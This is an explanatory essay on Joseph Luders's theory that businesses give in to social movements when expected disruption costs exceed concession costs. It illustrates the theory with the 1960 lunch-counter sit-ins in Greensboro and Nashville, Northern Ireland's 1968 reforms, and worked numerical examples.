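# Disruption Costs and Concession Costs: When Businesses Give In to Social Movements

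## Segregated business in the American South

When a social movement demands something of a business, the business can face two kinds of loss. Disruption costs come from the movement's actions, such as a boycott that empties a shop. Concession costs come from granting the demand, for instance when other customers leave because of it. The political scientist Joseph Luders (2012) argued in *Conclusion*, the last chapter of his book on the subject, that the relative size of the two generally predicts what the target (the business or authority the movement wants to change) will do. He developed the idea by studying the American South of the 1950s and 1960s, where the civil rights movement pressed lunch counters, bus companies, theatres and hotels to stop separating customers by race.

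That separation was called Jim Crow, after a character in a minstrel song of 1832. White Southerners built the system in the late nineteenth century, and *Protest Campaigns and Movement Success* (Biggs and Andrews, 2015) describes it as a response to city life. Sharecropping kept Black labourers subordinate in the countryside, but in towns strangers of both races met all day in streets, shops and trams, so segregation there required more elaborate rules. Growing industrial cities such as Birmingham, Charlotte and Atlanta adopted these rules first. By 1950 they governed even minor transactions. *A Retrospective on the Civil Rights Movement* (Morris, 1999) reports that Black customers bought clothes without trying them on, walked past empty "white only" seats after paying for food, and drove through the night because no hotel would take them.

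### Law, custom and the white customer

Segregation on trains and buses was largely required by law. The Civil Rights Act of 1875 had opened inns, theatres and public transport to everyone, but the Supreme Court struck it down in 1883. Between 1887 and 1892, twelve Southern and border states passed new segregation laws, according to *Civil Rights in America* (Salvatore, Garcia and colleagues, 2004), a study for the National Park Service. The Supreme Court upheld such laws in 1896 in *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the case of a man who had sat in the white car of a Louisiana train.

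Railway and streetcar companies often disliked segregation laws. The railway in the Plessy case helped to arrange the lawsuit because a second car cost money. Streetcar companies in most places opposed segregation bills, partly because they feared losing Black passengers. Black residents did boycott the streetcars in 25 Southern cities between 1900 and 1906. Some boycotts lasted weeks and others up to three years, but they failed because Black Southerners had lost the vote and no federal authority would back them.

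A statute or city ordinance required restaurants and lunch counters to segregate only in "some few instances", according to Pollitt (1960), in *Dime Store Demonstrations*, a law professor's record of the first sixty days of the 1960 sit-ins. Durham, North Carolina, had such an ordinance. Most owners elsewhere followed custom, and they feared that white customers would leave if Black customers sat down. The fear was old, and owners could have it without being prejudiced themselves. In the 1870s a Black barber in Chattanooga turned away Black men who wanted a shave. When they asked whether their money was not as good as a white man's, he answered, "Yes just as good, but there is not enough of it."

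People on both sides were sometimes vague about which rules were laws. Some North Carolina restaurant owners said they could not serve Black diners without installing two more toilets, though state law required separate toilets only in factories. In 1959 a policeman in Biloxi, Mississippi, ordered a Black doctor and his companions out of the sea, telling them a city ordinance reserved the beach for whites. Salvatore and colleagues note that no such ordinance existed.

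Even where no law required segregation, an owner who chose it could use the police to enforce it. *Sit-Ins And Boycotts*, from Stories of Struggle, describes how officers in South Carolina told students sitting in at a lunch counter to leave and arrested those who stayed, charging them with trespass or breach of the peace. In most places the owner could also have chosen to desegregate, so it makes sense to ask what each choice would have cost him.

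The strangest case was the "five-and-dime", a variety store that sold cheap household goods and usually had a lunch counter. Woolworth, Kress and the other national chains segregated their lunch counters only in the South, where they defended the practice as respecting local custom and being a good neighbour. They welcomed Black customers at all their other counters. In 1960, Black shoppers accounted for at least a quarter of business in Woolworth's 300 Southern branches, according to Time's *The South Complicated Hospitality*.

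Stores' rules for serving Black customers varied from town to town. Pollitt found that some refused them any service, some sold them food to carry out, some let them eat standing up, and some let them sit at the counter but not in a booth. After the sit-ins began, managers in Winston-Salem and Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and in Suffolk, Virginia, removed the stools and served everyone who would stand. Eating beside Black customers was evidently acceptable as long as everyone stood. LeRoy Collins, the governor of Florida, told a state-wide audience in March 1960 that it was unfair and immoral for a man to invite the whole public into his department store and then bar Black customers from one department. The stores had no good reply to this, but they depended on both white and Black customers, who wanted opposite things.

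### The campaigns, 1955 to 1964

For the first half of the twentieth century, the main opponent of Jim Crow was the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), founded in 1909, which worked mainly through the courts. Its greatest victory came in 1954, when the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in *Brown v. Board of Education*. In response, white Southerners formed the Citizens' Councils, whose members, businessmen and civic leaders, fired Black employees and refused credit to Black people who claimed their rights.

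Mass protest gradually replaced litigation. On 1 December 1955, police in Montgomery, Alabama, arrested Rosa Parks, a seamstress and NAACP member, for refusing to give up her bus seat to a white man. Black residents then boycotted the city's buses for about a year, led by a young minister, Martin Luther King Jr. The Supreme Court ruled against bus segregation on 13 November 1956, and King rode an unsegregated bus on 21 December. Morris regards Montgomery as the turning point because it showed that a whole community could sustain a protest as long as necessary. In 1957, King and other ministers founded the Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC), a network of activist clergy with no individual members, to spread the method.

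The bus boycott did not spread quickly. By 1960, 47 Southern cities had integrated their buses, but most were in the outer South, where integration came through lawsuits rather than boycotts. Alabama had outlawed the NAACP, and Andrews and Biggs, in *The Dynamics of Protest Diffusion*, describe the outlook for activists at the end of the 1950s as bleak.

On 1 February 1960 four students from a Black college in Greensboro, North Carolina, bought toothpaste and school supplies at Woolworth, sat down at its lunch counter, ordered coffee and stayed when the waitress refused to serve them. The Congress of Racial Equality (CORE), an organization committed to nonviolent direct action, had used this tactic in Chicago as early as 1943, but it caught on after Greensboro. By mid-April students had begun sit-ins in more than 60 cities, in every Southern state except Mississippi, usually along with pickets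 and boycotts. That month the students formed their own organization, the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC).

CORE organized the next campaign. On 4 May 1961 thirteen Freedom Riders, Black and white, left Washington on two buses to test whether Southern bus stations were obeying a Supreme Court ruling against segregated terminal restaurants. A mob firebombed one bus outside Anniston, Alabama, and other mobs beat riders in Birmingham and Montgomery. In September the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal regulator of trains and buses, ordered all carriers and terminals to end segregation by 1 November. By the end of the year CORE had surveyed two hundred Southern bus stations and found that most had complied.

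The movement lost in Albany, Georgia. SNCC workers tested the new order there on the day it took effect, protests grew through the winter, and King joined them. The police arrested hundreds but avoided brutality in front of the cameras, and the federal government largely stayed out. A boycott put the local bus company out of business in three weeks but did not integrate its buses. King left in the summer of 1962 without achieving any of his aims. The city closed its parks, and it admitted Black readers to the library only after removing all the chairs.

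The Birmingham campaign followed in 1963. That year President Kennedy, until then a cautious gradualist on civil rights, decided to seek a major civil rights law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination in hotels, restaurants, theatres and other public accommodations engaged in interstate commerce. Andrews and Gaby (2015) point out in *Local Protest and Federal Policy* that most of the protest targeted local businesses, but the movement influenced the law indirectly, through national politicians.

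### Unequal answers to the same protest

Businesses a few streets apart could respond quite differently to the same protesters. In 1958 Clara Luper, a schoolteacher who advised the NAACP's youth group in Oklahoma City, planned sit-ins at five downtown stores. Two agreed to desegregate without resistance. Katz Drugstore gave in after three days. Kress removed its stools and served the students standing. John A. Brown, a department store, waited until September, when the students had to go back to school.

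The results of the 1960 wave of protests also varied between cities. Department stores in Baltimore desegregated their restaurants after three weeks of protest. Six stores in Nashville took nearly three months, Greensboro's stores took almost six months, and Tampa's took slightly longer than Greensboro's. Atlanta's lunch counters stayed segregated until September 1961, and in 1964 only one in ten of the city's restaurants and three of its roughly 150 hotels and motels had desegregated. Salvatore and colleagues cite a sociologist's tally for the first year after Greensboro, which counted demonstrations in 104 communities, with a favourable result in 69 and failure in 29. Failures were concentrated in the Deep South. Salvatore and colleagues also give a success rate of 56.5 percent, which does not follow from those counts.

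Financial interests did not always end segregation. When the New York Yankees moved their spring training from St. Petersburg, Florida, to Fort Lauderdale, which had promised them desegregated facilities, St. Petersburg desegregated its ballpark to suit the teams that replaced them. But the Southern Association, a minor baseball league, shut down in 1961 rather than accept Black players.

Scholars of social movements were slow to study why some cities gave way to the sit-ins and others did not, and wrote much more about why the sit-ins began and how they spread. Those who studied the effects of movements mostly looked at the movements themselves or their political surroundings. From the 1970s they debated whether movements win by causing disruption or by building formal organizations. Later researchers counted members, funds and organizations, or asked whether a movement had allies in office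 and public opinion on its side. Biggs and Andrews report that two thirds of the studies in one large review, published in 2010, examined the influence of movement organizations without considering protest.

Some scholars doubted that protest matters much. Paul Burstein and Sarah Sausner argued in 2005 that collective action is too rare to affect policy, and that political parties and public opinion matter far more. Marco Giugni, who studied the ecology, anti-nuclear and peace movements, reached a similar view in 2007. He argued that movements are minorities with little power, so policy change probably comes from elsewhere. In support of this view, most studies that added up protest in a country or state and then looked for new laws a year later found no direct effect. One study of the Vietnam War even found that large, disruptive demonstrations drew the attention of Congress but made Congress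 less likely to vote for peace.

The Southern record also gives reason to doubt that sit-ins caused desegregation. Lunch counters in some cities desegregated without local protest, while Memphis and Atlanta resisted despite it. A city with a well-organized Black community and a moderate mayor might be more likely both to have sit-ins and to desegregate, in which case the sit-ins would get credit that belonged to the organization and the mayor. Biggs and Andrews built their study around this objection. Morris credits mass nonviolent protest with the overthrow of Jim Crow, but his historical argument is about the movement as a whole and cannot explain why Katz gave in and Brown's did not.

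Most of the sceptics' evidence, however, concerns legislatures, while roughly half of the civil rights protests in the South in 1960 and 1961 targeted businesses. Protest may well be too rare to move Congress in an ordinary year, but a few dozen students can fill every stool at a lunch counter on a Saturday. Giugni's point about weakness is harder to dismiss, because Brown's did outlast the students, at least that year. But Katz faced the same students and gave in after three days, so the outcome must have depended partly on the store and not only on the protesters' strength.

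## The two costs and the four predicted responses

Luders explained differences like the one between Katz and Brown's by looking at the movements' targets. He first published his argument in a 2006 article about businesses, *The Economics of Movement Success*, and expanded it in a book, *The Civil Rights Movement and the Logic of Social Change* (2010). Earlier studies of movement outcomes had often contradicted one another. In the book's opening chapter, *The Logic of Social Movement Outcomes*, Luders began by asking simply why targets give in.

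In his *Preface* (2010), Luders compared a target to the victim of a mugging. A mugger who demands "your money or your life" is using force, but the victim still has to choose between two losses and will normally choose the smaller. Similarly, a shopkeeper facing a boycott may lose some customers by holding out and others by giving in. Bystanders affect the choice, because a victim who expects help may refuse to pay. Luders thought that bystanders also weigh how much the mugging affects them against the danger of stepping in.

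### What counts as a cost

Luders defined concession costs as the "actual or anticipated losses resulting from acceding to movement demands". Turner and De Fazio quote this definition from Luders's book in *Vacillators or Resisters?* and apply it to the civil rights movement in Northern Ireland. Disruption costs are the losses that the movement itself causes. A store can incur them directly, as when students occupy stools that paying customers would have used, or indirectly, as when shoppers stay out of the city centre to avoid trouble.

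King (2011) divided the disruption caused by campaigns against corporations into two types. Market disruption, which King described citing Luders's article, interferes with a company's ability to gain or use resources such as money. Mediated disruption damages the company's reputation through news coverage. Under Luders's definition, a target should count both as disruption costs if it expects to lose something from them.

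People other than the protesters usually impose the concession cost. A restaurant owner who desegregates, for example, loses money because white diners leave. The loss is measured in sales for a shop and in votes for a politician, which is how Luders could extend an argument about lunch counters to mayors and presidents.

### Expected losses and actual losses

An owner has to decide before he knows either loss, so he relies on forecasts. In late 1959 the minister James Lawson and others asked two Nashville department store owners, Fred Harvey and John Sloan, to serve Black customers. Both declined without having tried it, saying that they would lose more business than they would gain. Nashville's stores eventually desegregated. The theory requires only that the owners acted on their original estimate, even if it was wrong.

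An owner can correct his forecast of the disruption cost sooner than his forecast of the concession cost. During a boycott he sees the disruption cost in each day's sales, but he learns the concession cost directly only by conceding. An owner who greatly overestimates how many white customers would leave may therefore hold out for years without discovering his mistake, unless a store nearby or in another town desegregates and he can see what happens to it.

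Forecasts are also hard to study because researchers cannot observe them directly. If a researcher infers the costs from the outcome, the theory becomes impossible to refute. In Oklahoma City, for example, this would mean saying that Katz must have had high disruption costs because it gave in, and that Brown's must have had low ones because it did not. Luders tried to avoid this by looking for evidence of what targets thought at the time in internal documents, interviews and newspaper articles. For the case studies in *Local Struggles* (2010), he chose targets and third parties whose costs differed in size, to see whether they responded to their "cost perceptions" as he predicted. This is better than inferring costs from the outcome, though an owner who explains himself to a newspaper may have reasons to exaggerate his losses.

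### The grid

Each cost can be high or low, which gives four combinations. Luders gave each one a name and a prediction.

| | Low concession cost | High concession cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Low disruption cost** | Conformer: follows local custom | Resister: holds out firmly |
| **High disruption cost** | Accommodator: concedes | Vacillator: swings between token concessions, negotiation and repression |

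Luders uses the same four names in his 2006 article and his 2010 book. The article is about businesses, and in it he calls a firm's exposure to the two costs its "economic opportunity structure". In the book he also applies the same reasoning to public officials and third parties.

As one would guess, accommodators give in and resisters hold out. The prediction for conformers is less obvious because it depends on what other businesses in town do. A shop that would lose little by either segregating or desegregating will segregate in a segregated town and desegregate if the rest of the town does, perhaps without ever being picketed. Its owner might look like an opponent of the movement one year and a convert the next, although his costs have hardly changed. This may explain why some lunch counters desegregated without local protest.

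In *The Calculus of Compromise* (2010), Luders argued that for most white Southerners the economic or political cost of accepting civil rights demands was low. Most preferred segregation, but few gained much from it. Bayard Rustin, an organizer in the movement, called Jim Crow an "imposing but hollow structure". The fiercest opposition came from resisters, particular interests that stood to lose a great deal by conceding and that the protests could barely hurt. If Luders is right, opinion polls would have overstated how hard segregation was to defeat, because they measured people's preferences but not how much they would give up to keep it.

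### One movement, several answers

The costs depend on the target and the demand. Luders stressed that a movement has several goals, each with its own concession cost, and that the same tactic hurts some targets more than others. One movement can therefore meet all four responses at once.

In a hypothetical example, students ask four business owners with the same views about race to seat Black customers. The variety store depends on Black shoppers, who are boycotting it, and few white people eat at its counter, so it is an accommodator. The diner has only white regulars, who would go elsewhere if it agreed, so it is a resister. The department store is a vacillator because it could lose many Black customers by refusing and many white customers by agreeing. The railway station café is a conformer because travellers of both races have nowhere else to eat and will keep buying from it whatever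 the owner decides.

Changing the demand can move a target to a different cell of the grid. If the students ask the diner only to take down a "white only" sign from its drinking fountain, the regulars may complain but keep coming, and the diner would then face almost no concession cost.

The civil rights movement in Northern Ireland in 1968 is a real example, with a government as its target. The movement wanted an end to discrimination in employment, fair access to public housing for the Catholic minority, and a vote for every adult in local elections, where only ratepayers could vote and companies had votes of their own. On 5 October police attacked a march in Derry with batons in front of Irish television cameras. The unionist government depended on Protestant voters who wanted to remain in the United Kingdom. The British prime minister, Harold Wilson, then threatened to cut off its money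 and impose universal suffrage if it did not act.

Turner and De Fazio used cabinet minutes to trace the ministers' reasoning. They found that ministers expected universal suffrage to anger loyalists, the government's most militant supporters, and to give more votes to Catholics who opposed the government. Ministers expected housing reform to lose votes too, but far fewer. On 13 November the home affairs minister, William Craig, banned all but "customary" marches in Derry for a month. On 22 November the prime minister, Terence O'Neill, announced a five-point plan that dealt with housing, provided for an official to hear complaints and abolished the company vote, but left out universal suffrage.

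Within ten days, the government had granted the demands with lower concession costs, withheld the one with a high concession cost and banned the marches. Turner and De Fazio classed O'Neill and most of his cabinet as vacillators. They also found that Craig, who faced the same pressures, behaved like a resister throughout, which is hard to explain with any purely rational account. Their evidence comes from one government, and they picked Northern Ireland partly because it resembled the American South. But it is good evidence, because a secretary recorded the ministers' private discussions of both costs.

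### Working out the sum

In Luders's account, a target concedes when the disruption cost it expects (D) is greater than the concession cost it expects (C).

Each cost has three parts:

D = weekly loss from the protest × weeks the target expects it to last × probability that it happens

C = weekly loss from conceding × weeks the target expects that loss to last × probability that it happens

When losses come from several sources, such as departing customers and an organized boycott by opponents, the target works out each loss and adds them up.

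In an invented example, sit-ins cost a store 300 a week. They are already under way, so their probability is 1, and the owner expects them to last 20 weeks, which makes the disruption cost, D, 6,000. If he desegregates, he expects to lose 100 a week of white trade for a year, until people get used to it. The concession cost, C, is then 5,200, which is less than D, so he concedes.

Now suppose that segregationists are certain to boycott any store that gives in, and that this doubles the weekly loss to 200. C rises to 10,400 and he holds out, even though the students are costing him as much as before. Suppose instead that all his rivals desegregate at the same time. White customers who want a segregated lunch have fewer places to go, so the weekly loss falls to 50, C falls to 2,600, and he concedes readily.

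| The store desegregates... | Weekly loss | C over a year | Owner's choice when D is 6,000 | Weeks of sit-ins needed before he concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alone | 100 | 5,200 | concedes | 18 |
| alone, and opponents boycott it | 200 | 10,400 | holds out | 35 |
| together with its rivals | 50 | 2,600 | concedes | 9 |

The last column shows how much third parties can help either side. The students need to hold out only half as long if they persuade the rivals to concede as well, but about twice as long if opponents organize a boycott.

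Even an unlikely boycott by opponents can stop the owner from conceding. If he thinks its probability is q, his expected concession cost is 5,200 × (1 + q), which exceeds 6,000 when q is a little over 15 percent. Luders's observation that few white Southerners answered the segregationists' call to resist amounts to a claim that q was low in most places, but the owner's decision depended on whether he knew this.

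The length of a protest matters as much as the weekly loss, and the movement can influence how long the owner expects it to last. The approaching school year made it easier for Brown's to hold out. If the hypothetical owner expected the students to leave after 10 weeks, D would be only 3,000 and he would wait. An owner who remembered the Montgomery bus boycott might expect the protest to last much longer than 20 weeks.

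Past losses don't affect the owner's decision, because he cannot get them back by conceding. If he has held out for ten weeks, he has lost 3,000. If he still thinks the sit-ins will stop in week 20, holding out will cost him another 3,000. That is less than the 5,200 it would cost to concede, so he has more reason to hold out than he had on the first day. A protest with a known end date therefore puts less pressure on him as the date approaches. He gives in at week 10 only if he has come to believe that the students can last at least 18 more weeks, or if conceding has become cheaper. On this reasoning, something must have changed the forecasts of Greensboro's store owners during the months they held out, and their accumulated losses would not show what it was.

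D should also include only the losses that conceding would end. If 100 of the 300 the owner loses each week comes from shoppers avoiding the whole street because of protests at other stores, conceding alone recovers only 200 a week, or 4,000 over the 20 weeks. That is less than the 5,200 concession cost, so he holds out. If every store on the street concedes, he recovers the full 300 a week and his concession cost falls, which is one reason to settle jointly.

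### When both costs are high

The rule and the grid give different predictions when both costs are large or both are small. If all the invented store's figures are multiplied by ten, D is 60,000 and C is 52,000. The rule still predicts that the owner will concede, since it considers only which cost is larger. On the grid he becomes a vacillator, who will stall, negotiate, offer something small and perhaps call the police. If the figures shrink until D is 60 and C is 52, the rule again predicts that he will concede, but the grid classes him as a conformer, who does whatever his neighbours do.

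Part of the disagreement disappears once the owner has more than two options. At the original store, holding out costs 6,000 and conceding costs 5,200. If he takes out the stools, as some managers did, he might lose 20 a week in lunches for a year, or 1,040, but satisfy enough people to halve the protest losses to 3,000. The total would be 4,040, less than either alternative, so an owner strictly following the rule would remove the stools. Or he might have the students arrested, expecting this to cut the sit-ins from 20 weeks to 10 and the cost of holding out to 3,000. If the arrests bring more students downtown instead, his forecast was wrong, and he goes back to negotiating. He seems indecisive to an observer, but each time he chose the option he expected to be cheapest.

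He would take the trouble because the costs are large. With 60,000 at stake, it is worth paying a lawyer, meeting the mayor and trying the stools, whereas with 60 at stake it is easier to copy the shop next door. So the rule seems the better guide to whether a target eventually gives in, and the grid to what it does in the meantime. Their predictions also differ if a vacillator never settles. The rule always predicts an outcome unless the costs are exactly equal, but a vacillator could in principle keep changing course for as long as both pressures last.

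In a comment endorsing the book, the sociologist David Meyer concluded from such cross-pressures that activists can win by making it possible for authorities to concede and still manage the other pressures on them. In the invented example, the students can raise the disruption cost by staying longer or help to lower the concession cost by bringing in the rivals. On the grid, a vacillator becomes an accommodator when its concession cost falls, even if disruption does not increase.

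Companies also act in ways that do not fit any of the four cells. The chapter *Managing Protest* lists six strategic orientations that corporations take toward protest: avoidance, acquiescence, compromise, sidestepping, confrontation and prevention. Luders expected accommodators to acquiesce and resisters to confront, and compromise is part of what vacillators do. The other three are harder to place. A company that practises prevention acts before a movement has imposed any cost on it, so it must be responding entirely to a forecast. Some firms have set up specialized internal units to handle protest, which suggests that they expect to need such forecasts regularly.

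Another weakness of the grid is that a researcher has to decide where "low" ends and "high" begins. The rule avoids this problem by comparing the two costs only with each other. Placing a target on the grid means comparing each cost with what the target can afford, so the same loss can be high for one business and low for another. Sit-in losses of 6,000 might have closed a family café, but Woolworth could have absorbed them easily.

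## Which businesses protest could hurt: the 1960 sit-ins and differences between industries

Woolworth gave in at Greensboro, although it could easily have survived a bad year at one branch. Enough of that store's figures survive to estimate where its losses came from, and most of the losses had little to do with the lunch counter.

### Greensboro, February to July 1960

Clarence "Curly" Harris, the store's manager, at first told the waitress to ignore the four students who sat down on 1 February, hoping they would get bored and leave, according to Alston's *Greensboro Sit-Ins at Woolworth's, February-July 1960*, a history written for the local university's library. About sixteen more students came the next day. On the third day protesters filled 63 of the store's 65 seats and began sitting in at Kress nearby, and by the fifth day there were more than three hundred of them. White men and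 teenagers came downtown to heckle, and police arrested three white men, one for setting fire to a Black man's coat. That Saturday the crowded store closed for half the day after someone phoned in a bomb threat.

The students then suspended the sit-ins so that a committee under Ed Zane, a city councillor, could look for a compromise. The committee proposed that stores open to all customers should integrate about two thirds of their lunch seating and keep the rest for whites. The merchants refused. They wanted the same rules to apply to restaurants, according to the Southern Regional Council's *Student Protest Movement* (1960), a running record of the protests kept by an organization that promoted interracial cooperation. The Greensboro Daily News replied, much as Governor Collins had argued in Florida, that the variety stores had already set themselves apart from restaurants by serving everyone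 at their other counters. Some student leaders also denied that they had agreed to the plan.

On 1 April the sit-ins resumed. As many as 1,200 students picketed, and Woolworth closed its lunch counter. Kress roped off its counter to control who came in. Police arrested about 45 students who walked into the roped area, including three of the original four, according to EBSCO's *Greensboro Sit-Ins*. When the colleges broke up in May, high school students and other residents kept the sit-ins, pickets and boycotts going, according to NCpedia, an encyclopedia of North Carolina. Harris might have hoped the break would bring relief, since the school calendar had helped Brown's in Oklahoma City.

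On 25 July the Woolworth counter served Black customers for the first time, starting with some of the store's own employees. Alston writes that Harris had known since April that he would have to integrate, because the regional office had ordered it and let him choose the date. According to NCpedia, by June he was desperate for a solution and afraid of losing his job, and the company's Atlanta office approved the change. By late July many of the college students had left town, the newspapers printed little about the change, and few Black customers came to eat. This made it one of the least costly times for Harris to find out how his white customers would react.

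### What the store lost, and from whom

According to Object of History's *Segregation is Wrong*, the Greensboro store lost $200,000 in sales in 1960, with sales down 20 percent and profits down 50 percent. The U.S. Census Bureau (2025) gives a similar figure for the period up to July alone, or $2.1 million in 2024 dollars. According to NCpedia, sales fell by half, but that figure appears to be the drop in profits.

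Profits fell faster than sales because stores still had to pay rent and wages when they sold less. Suppose a store sells goods for 100 that cost it 75 and spends 15 on rent and staff, leaving a profit of 10. If sales fall by a fifth to 80, the goods cost 60, rent and staff still cost 15, and profit falls by half to 5.

The occupied seats were the most visible loss, but most of the $200,000 must have been lost in the rest of the store. A lunch-counter meal of a cheeseburger, fries and a Coke cost about 60 cents, according to the Civil Rights Movement Archive. If each of the 65 seats normally sold ten such meals a day, six days a week, then losing all those sales from 1 February to 25 July would have cost about $58,500. That is less than a third of the total, and the counter was open for part of that time.

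Some of the fall in sales came from Black shoppers who stopped buying there, but how much depends on their share of the store's trade, which is uncertain. Harris, the manager, put it at only 5 percent. If so, a boycott by all of them could explain only a quarter of the fall. But Time's estimate for Woolworth's Southern branches as a whole was at least 25 percent, and at that level a boycott alone could explain the whole fall. Harris had some reason to play down his dependence on people he had refused to seat. However, his store may really have been unusual, because he suggested in *Sit-In, Feb. 1, 1960, F.W. Woolworth, Greensboro, NC, 1957-1985*, a scrapbook he compiled in the 1980s, that Black customers made up a much larger share in nearby Winston-Salem.

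A customer count from Pine Bluff, Arkansas, is a more direct measure of a boycott. In nine hours on one day that spring, the NAACP counted 34 Black customers in Woolworth, 72 in Newberry's and 2,085 in Kress. Black residents were boycotting Woolworth and Newberry's but not Kress, because its Pine Bluff store had no lunch counter. The NAACP was not a neutral observer, and without a count from before the boycott nobody can say how many of the 2,085 had switched stores, but the gap is very large. The boycott may have held because Black shoppers could buy the same household goods at Kress. In a town where every variety store had a segregated counter, they would have had to go without or travel. The Southern Regional Council called the effectiveness of boycotts elsewhere "disputed" and reported strong opposition to them among Black residents of Savannah and Little Rock.

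White shoppers account for the rest of the Greensboro loss. Many of them stayed away from downtown to avoid trouble, according to EBSCO, and Harris recorded that he lost business from students at the Woman's College, a mostly white college whose students had joined the sit-in in small numbers. Shoppers could want to avoid hecklers, pickets and police whatever they thought of segregation, so the hecklers who came to defend the segregated lunch counter probably added to the store's losses.

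Woolworth also faced pickets at its Northern stores, even though their lunch counters already served everyone. The New York Times (1960) reported that in February 1960 CORE put thirty pickets outside the Woolworth's on 125th Street in Harlem, and a local Democratic club picketed a Kress store in East Harlem. A photograph in the Chicago Defender (1960) the next month shows student leaders from Raleigh and Portsmouth on a picket line with members of a garment workers' union. More than 1,000 union workers had used their lunch hour to picket three of the largest Woolworth stores in midtown Manhattan.

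Woolworth held its annual meeting that year in Watertown, New York. Students picketed outside, and Time reported that Barbara Broxton, a twenty-year-old student from Florida who had left jail two weeks before, was one of the first people to speak from the floor. In the spring of 1961 CORE was still urging people outside the South to boycott the variety chains. It is unclear how much Northern trade Woolworth lost. But it had many stores in the North, so a small percentage lost across them could outweigh a large percentage lost in Greensboro.

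### Nashville, February to May 1960

Organizers in Nashville had prepared for longer. James Lawson had trained students and residents in nonviolent protest, and small groups tested the downtown lunch counters in November and December 1959, around the time the department store owners Harvey and Sloan turned him down, according to the Tennessee Encyclopedia's *Sit-ins, Nashville*. On Saturday 13 February 1960 students bought small items at Kress, Woolworth and McClellan's and sat down to eat. All three stores closed their lunch counters within two hours. Over the next three months the students also went to Grant's variety store, Walgreen's drugstore, two bus terminals, and Harvey's and Sloan's own department stores, according to Tennessee State University's *Nashville Sit-Ins (1959-1961)*.

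Nashville's mayor also appointed a committee, which proposed a ninety-day trial in which each store would integrate part of one eating area. The students rejected it on 9 April because it involved "the same stigma", and the merchants seemed no keener on it. Shortly before Easter, one of the busiest seasons for clothes shops, most of Nashville's Black residents stopped buying anything downtown. The Tennessee Encyclopedia puts the loss at about 20 percent of business revenue.

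On 19 April a bomb damaged the home of Z. Alexander Looby, a city councillor and the students' lawyer. More than 2,000 people marched to City Hall, where Diane Nash, a student leader, asked Mayor Ben West whether the lunch counters should be desegregated, and he said yes. Merchants and protest leaders had been negotiating in secret for weeks and reached an agreement in early May, according to BlackPast's *Nashville Sit-Ins (1960)* (2016). On 10 May six stores served Black customers, who came in groups of two or three during the afternoon. (Biggs and Andrews date this to 11 May.)

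The reported fall in sales was about the same in both cities, yet Nashville's stores settled in half the time. One difference is that the Nashville boycott covered the whole downtown, so merchants without lunch counters also suffered and had a reason to press for a settlement. In Greensboro the protest fell hardest on Woolworth and Kress, and Harris complained that the press blamed only those two. Nashville's mayor had also said publicly what the merchants were about to do, which must have made it easier. Two cities are too few to show how much each of these differences mattered. Nashville's settlement was narrow, and sit-ins resumed there in November because most other eating places still refused Black customers.

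### Why chains and downtown stores were exposed

According to Biggs and Andrews, Luders argued that three kinds of business were especially vulnerable to disruption: downtown businesses, those that depended on Black customers, and branches of national companies whose reputations could suffer outside the South. The variety chains fit all three descriptions.

The stores were downtown, where student protesters could easily reach them. Few suburban malls existed in 1960, and most people still did their main shopping downtown. The four Greensboro students walked from their college library to Woolworth in fifteen minutes. Time's *Revolt at Kress* reported that Kress had kept its 261 stores downtown while its competitors expanded into the suburbs, and that its sales had fallen from $176.2 million in 1952 to $158.6 million later in the decade. If shoppers began avoiding city centres, Kress would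 have fewer suburban sales to rely on than its rivals.

Variety stores also sold many kinds of goods, so a store that kept its lunch counter white risked all its sales to Black customers at its other counters. Because the chains had national reputations, segregation in their Southern branches could hurt their stores that had no segregated counter.

Managers could see these dangers before any student arrived. In San Antonio, Texas, six variety stores and a city-wide drugstore chain began serving everyone in March 1960 after an ultimatum and a conference. The Civil Rights Movement Archive (1960) lists no sit-in there that spring. The Southern Regional Council credited the change to talks that church and civic leaders had begun. That summer, Woolworth, Kress and Grant branches desegregated their lunch counters in Durham, Chattanooga and Miami. Time counted 32 other cities and counties where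 counters had been desegregated since February.

### What held the managers back

Most of the chains resisted for months despite this exposure, and one reason may be that each feared losing customers if it desegregated alone. Jibreel Khazan, then called Ezell Blair Jr., was one of the original four students. In an interview in Byrne (2015), in *Curly Harris Papers*, he recalled Harris telling them on the first day that he could not serve them because the other stores would take his business and he would have to close. Harris claimed in his scrapbook that he later offered, at a meeting of business owners, to desegregate if the others did, and that all of them refused. He wanted the city to pass an ordinance that covered every store. Both men were speaking long afterwards, and Harris was defending his record, but their accounts are consistent even though they were on opposite sides of the dispute.

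Managers of chain stores had an extra reason not to act first. In Austin, Texas, the managers of Woolworth and Kress refused to desegregate unless locally owned stores joined them, because they feared being singled out as "Yankee Merchants". The reputation that exposed a chain to pickets in New York could also make it look like an outsider in Texas. Local owners feared harm beyond their own shops. *The Regional Economic Impact of the Civil Rights Act of 1964* (Wright, 2015) reports that the owner of Meyer's Department Store in Greensboro predicted desegregation would turn the area into "a kind of ghetto".

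A branch manager and his company also stood to lose different amounts. If white customers left, Harris's own sales would fall, and he told Khazan that he had spent thirty years building up the store. The damage from pickets in Manhattan fell on other managers and on the company as a whole. Conceding could therefore hurt Harris and still benefit Woolworth, so it makes sense that the order came from the regional office. Before that, the policy of following local custom had left him to decide alone and take the blame for the result. Harris (1980), in *Review of Miles Wolff's book Lunch at the five And ten*, insisted that he had opposed coercion, not integration as such. That may be true, but it does not explain why he waited until the pressure came.

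For several months the Greensboro stores behaved much as Luders expected of vacillators. They rejected the committee's compromise, closed one counter, roped off another, and finally gave in. They wavered because they expected conceding to be costly, but they overestimated that cost. According to Wright's *Southern Business and Public Accommodations*, most chains found white customers' reaction much milder than they had feared. One manager, quoted in History News Network's *Review of Gavin Wright's "Sharing the Prize"*, said he would have supported the change from the start had he known how easy it would be.

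Harris fared worse. He wrote that his store's sales recovered but its profits never did, and that the sit-ins had damaged Woolworth's image. He also wrote that shopping in downtown Greensboro declined over the following years, which would have hurt the store anyway, so his figures cannot show how much of the damage came from conceding, from holding out for six months, or from other causes.

### Other industries

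The sit-ins reached lunch counters first, and other businesses changed more slowly. Of the 560 cities the Justice Department was tracking in May 1963, 204 (roughly 36 percent) had at least one desegregated lunch counter, 163 (29 percent) had at least one desegregated hotel or motel, 141 (25 percent) had at least one desegregated restaurant, and 109 (19 percent) had at least one desegregated theatre.

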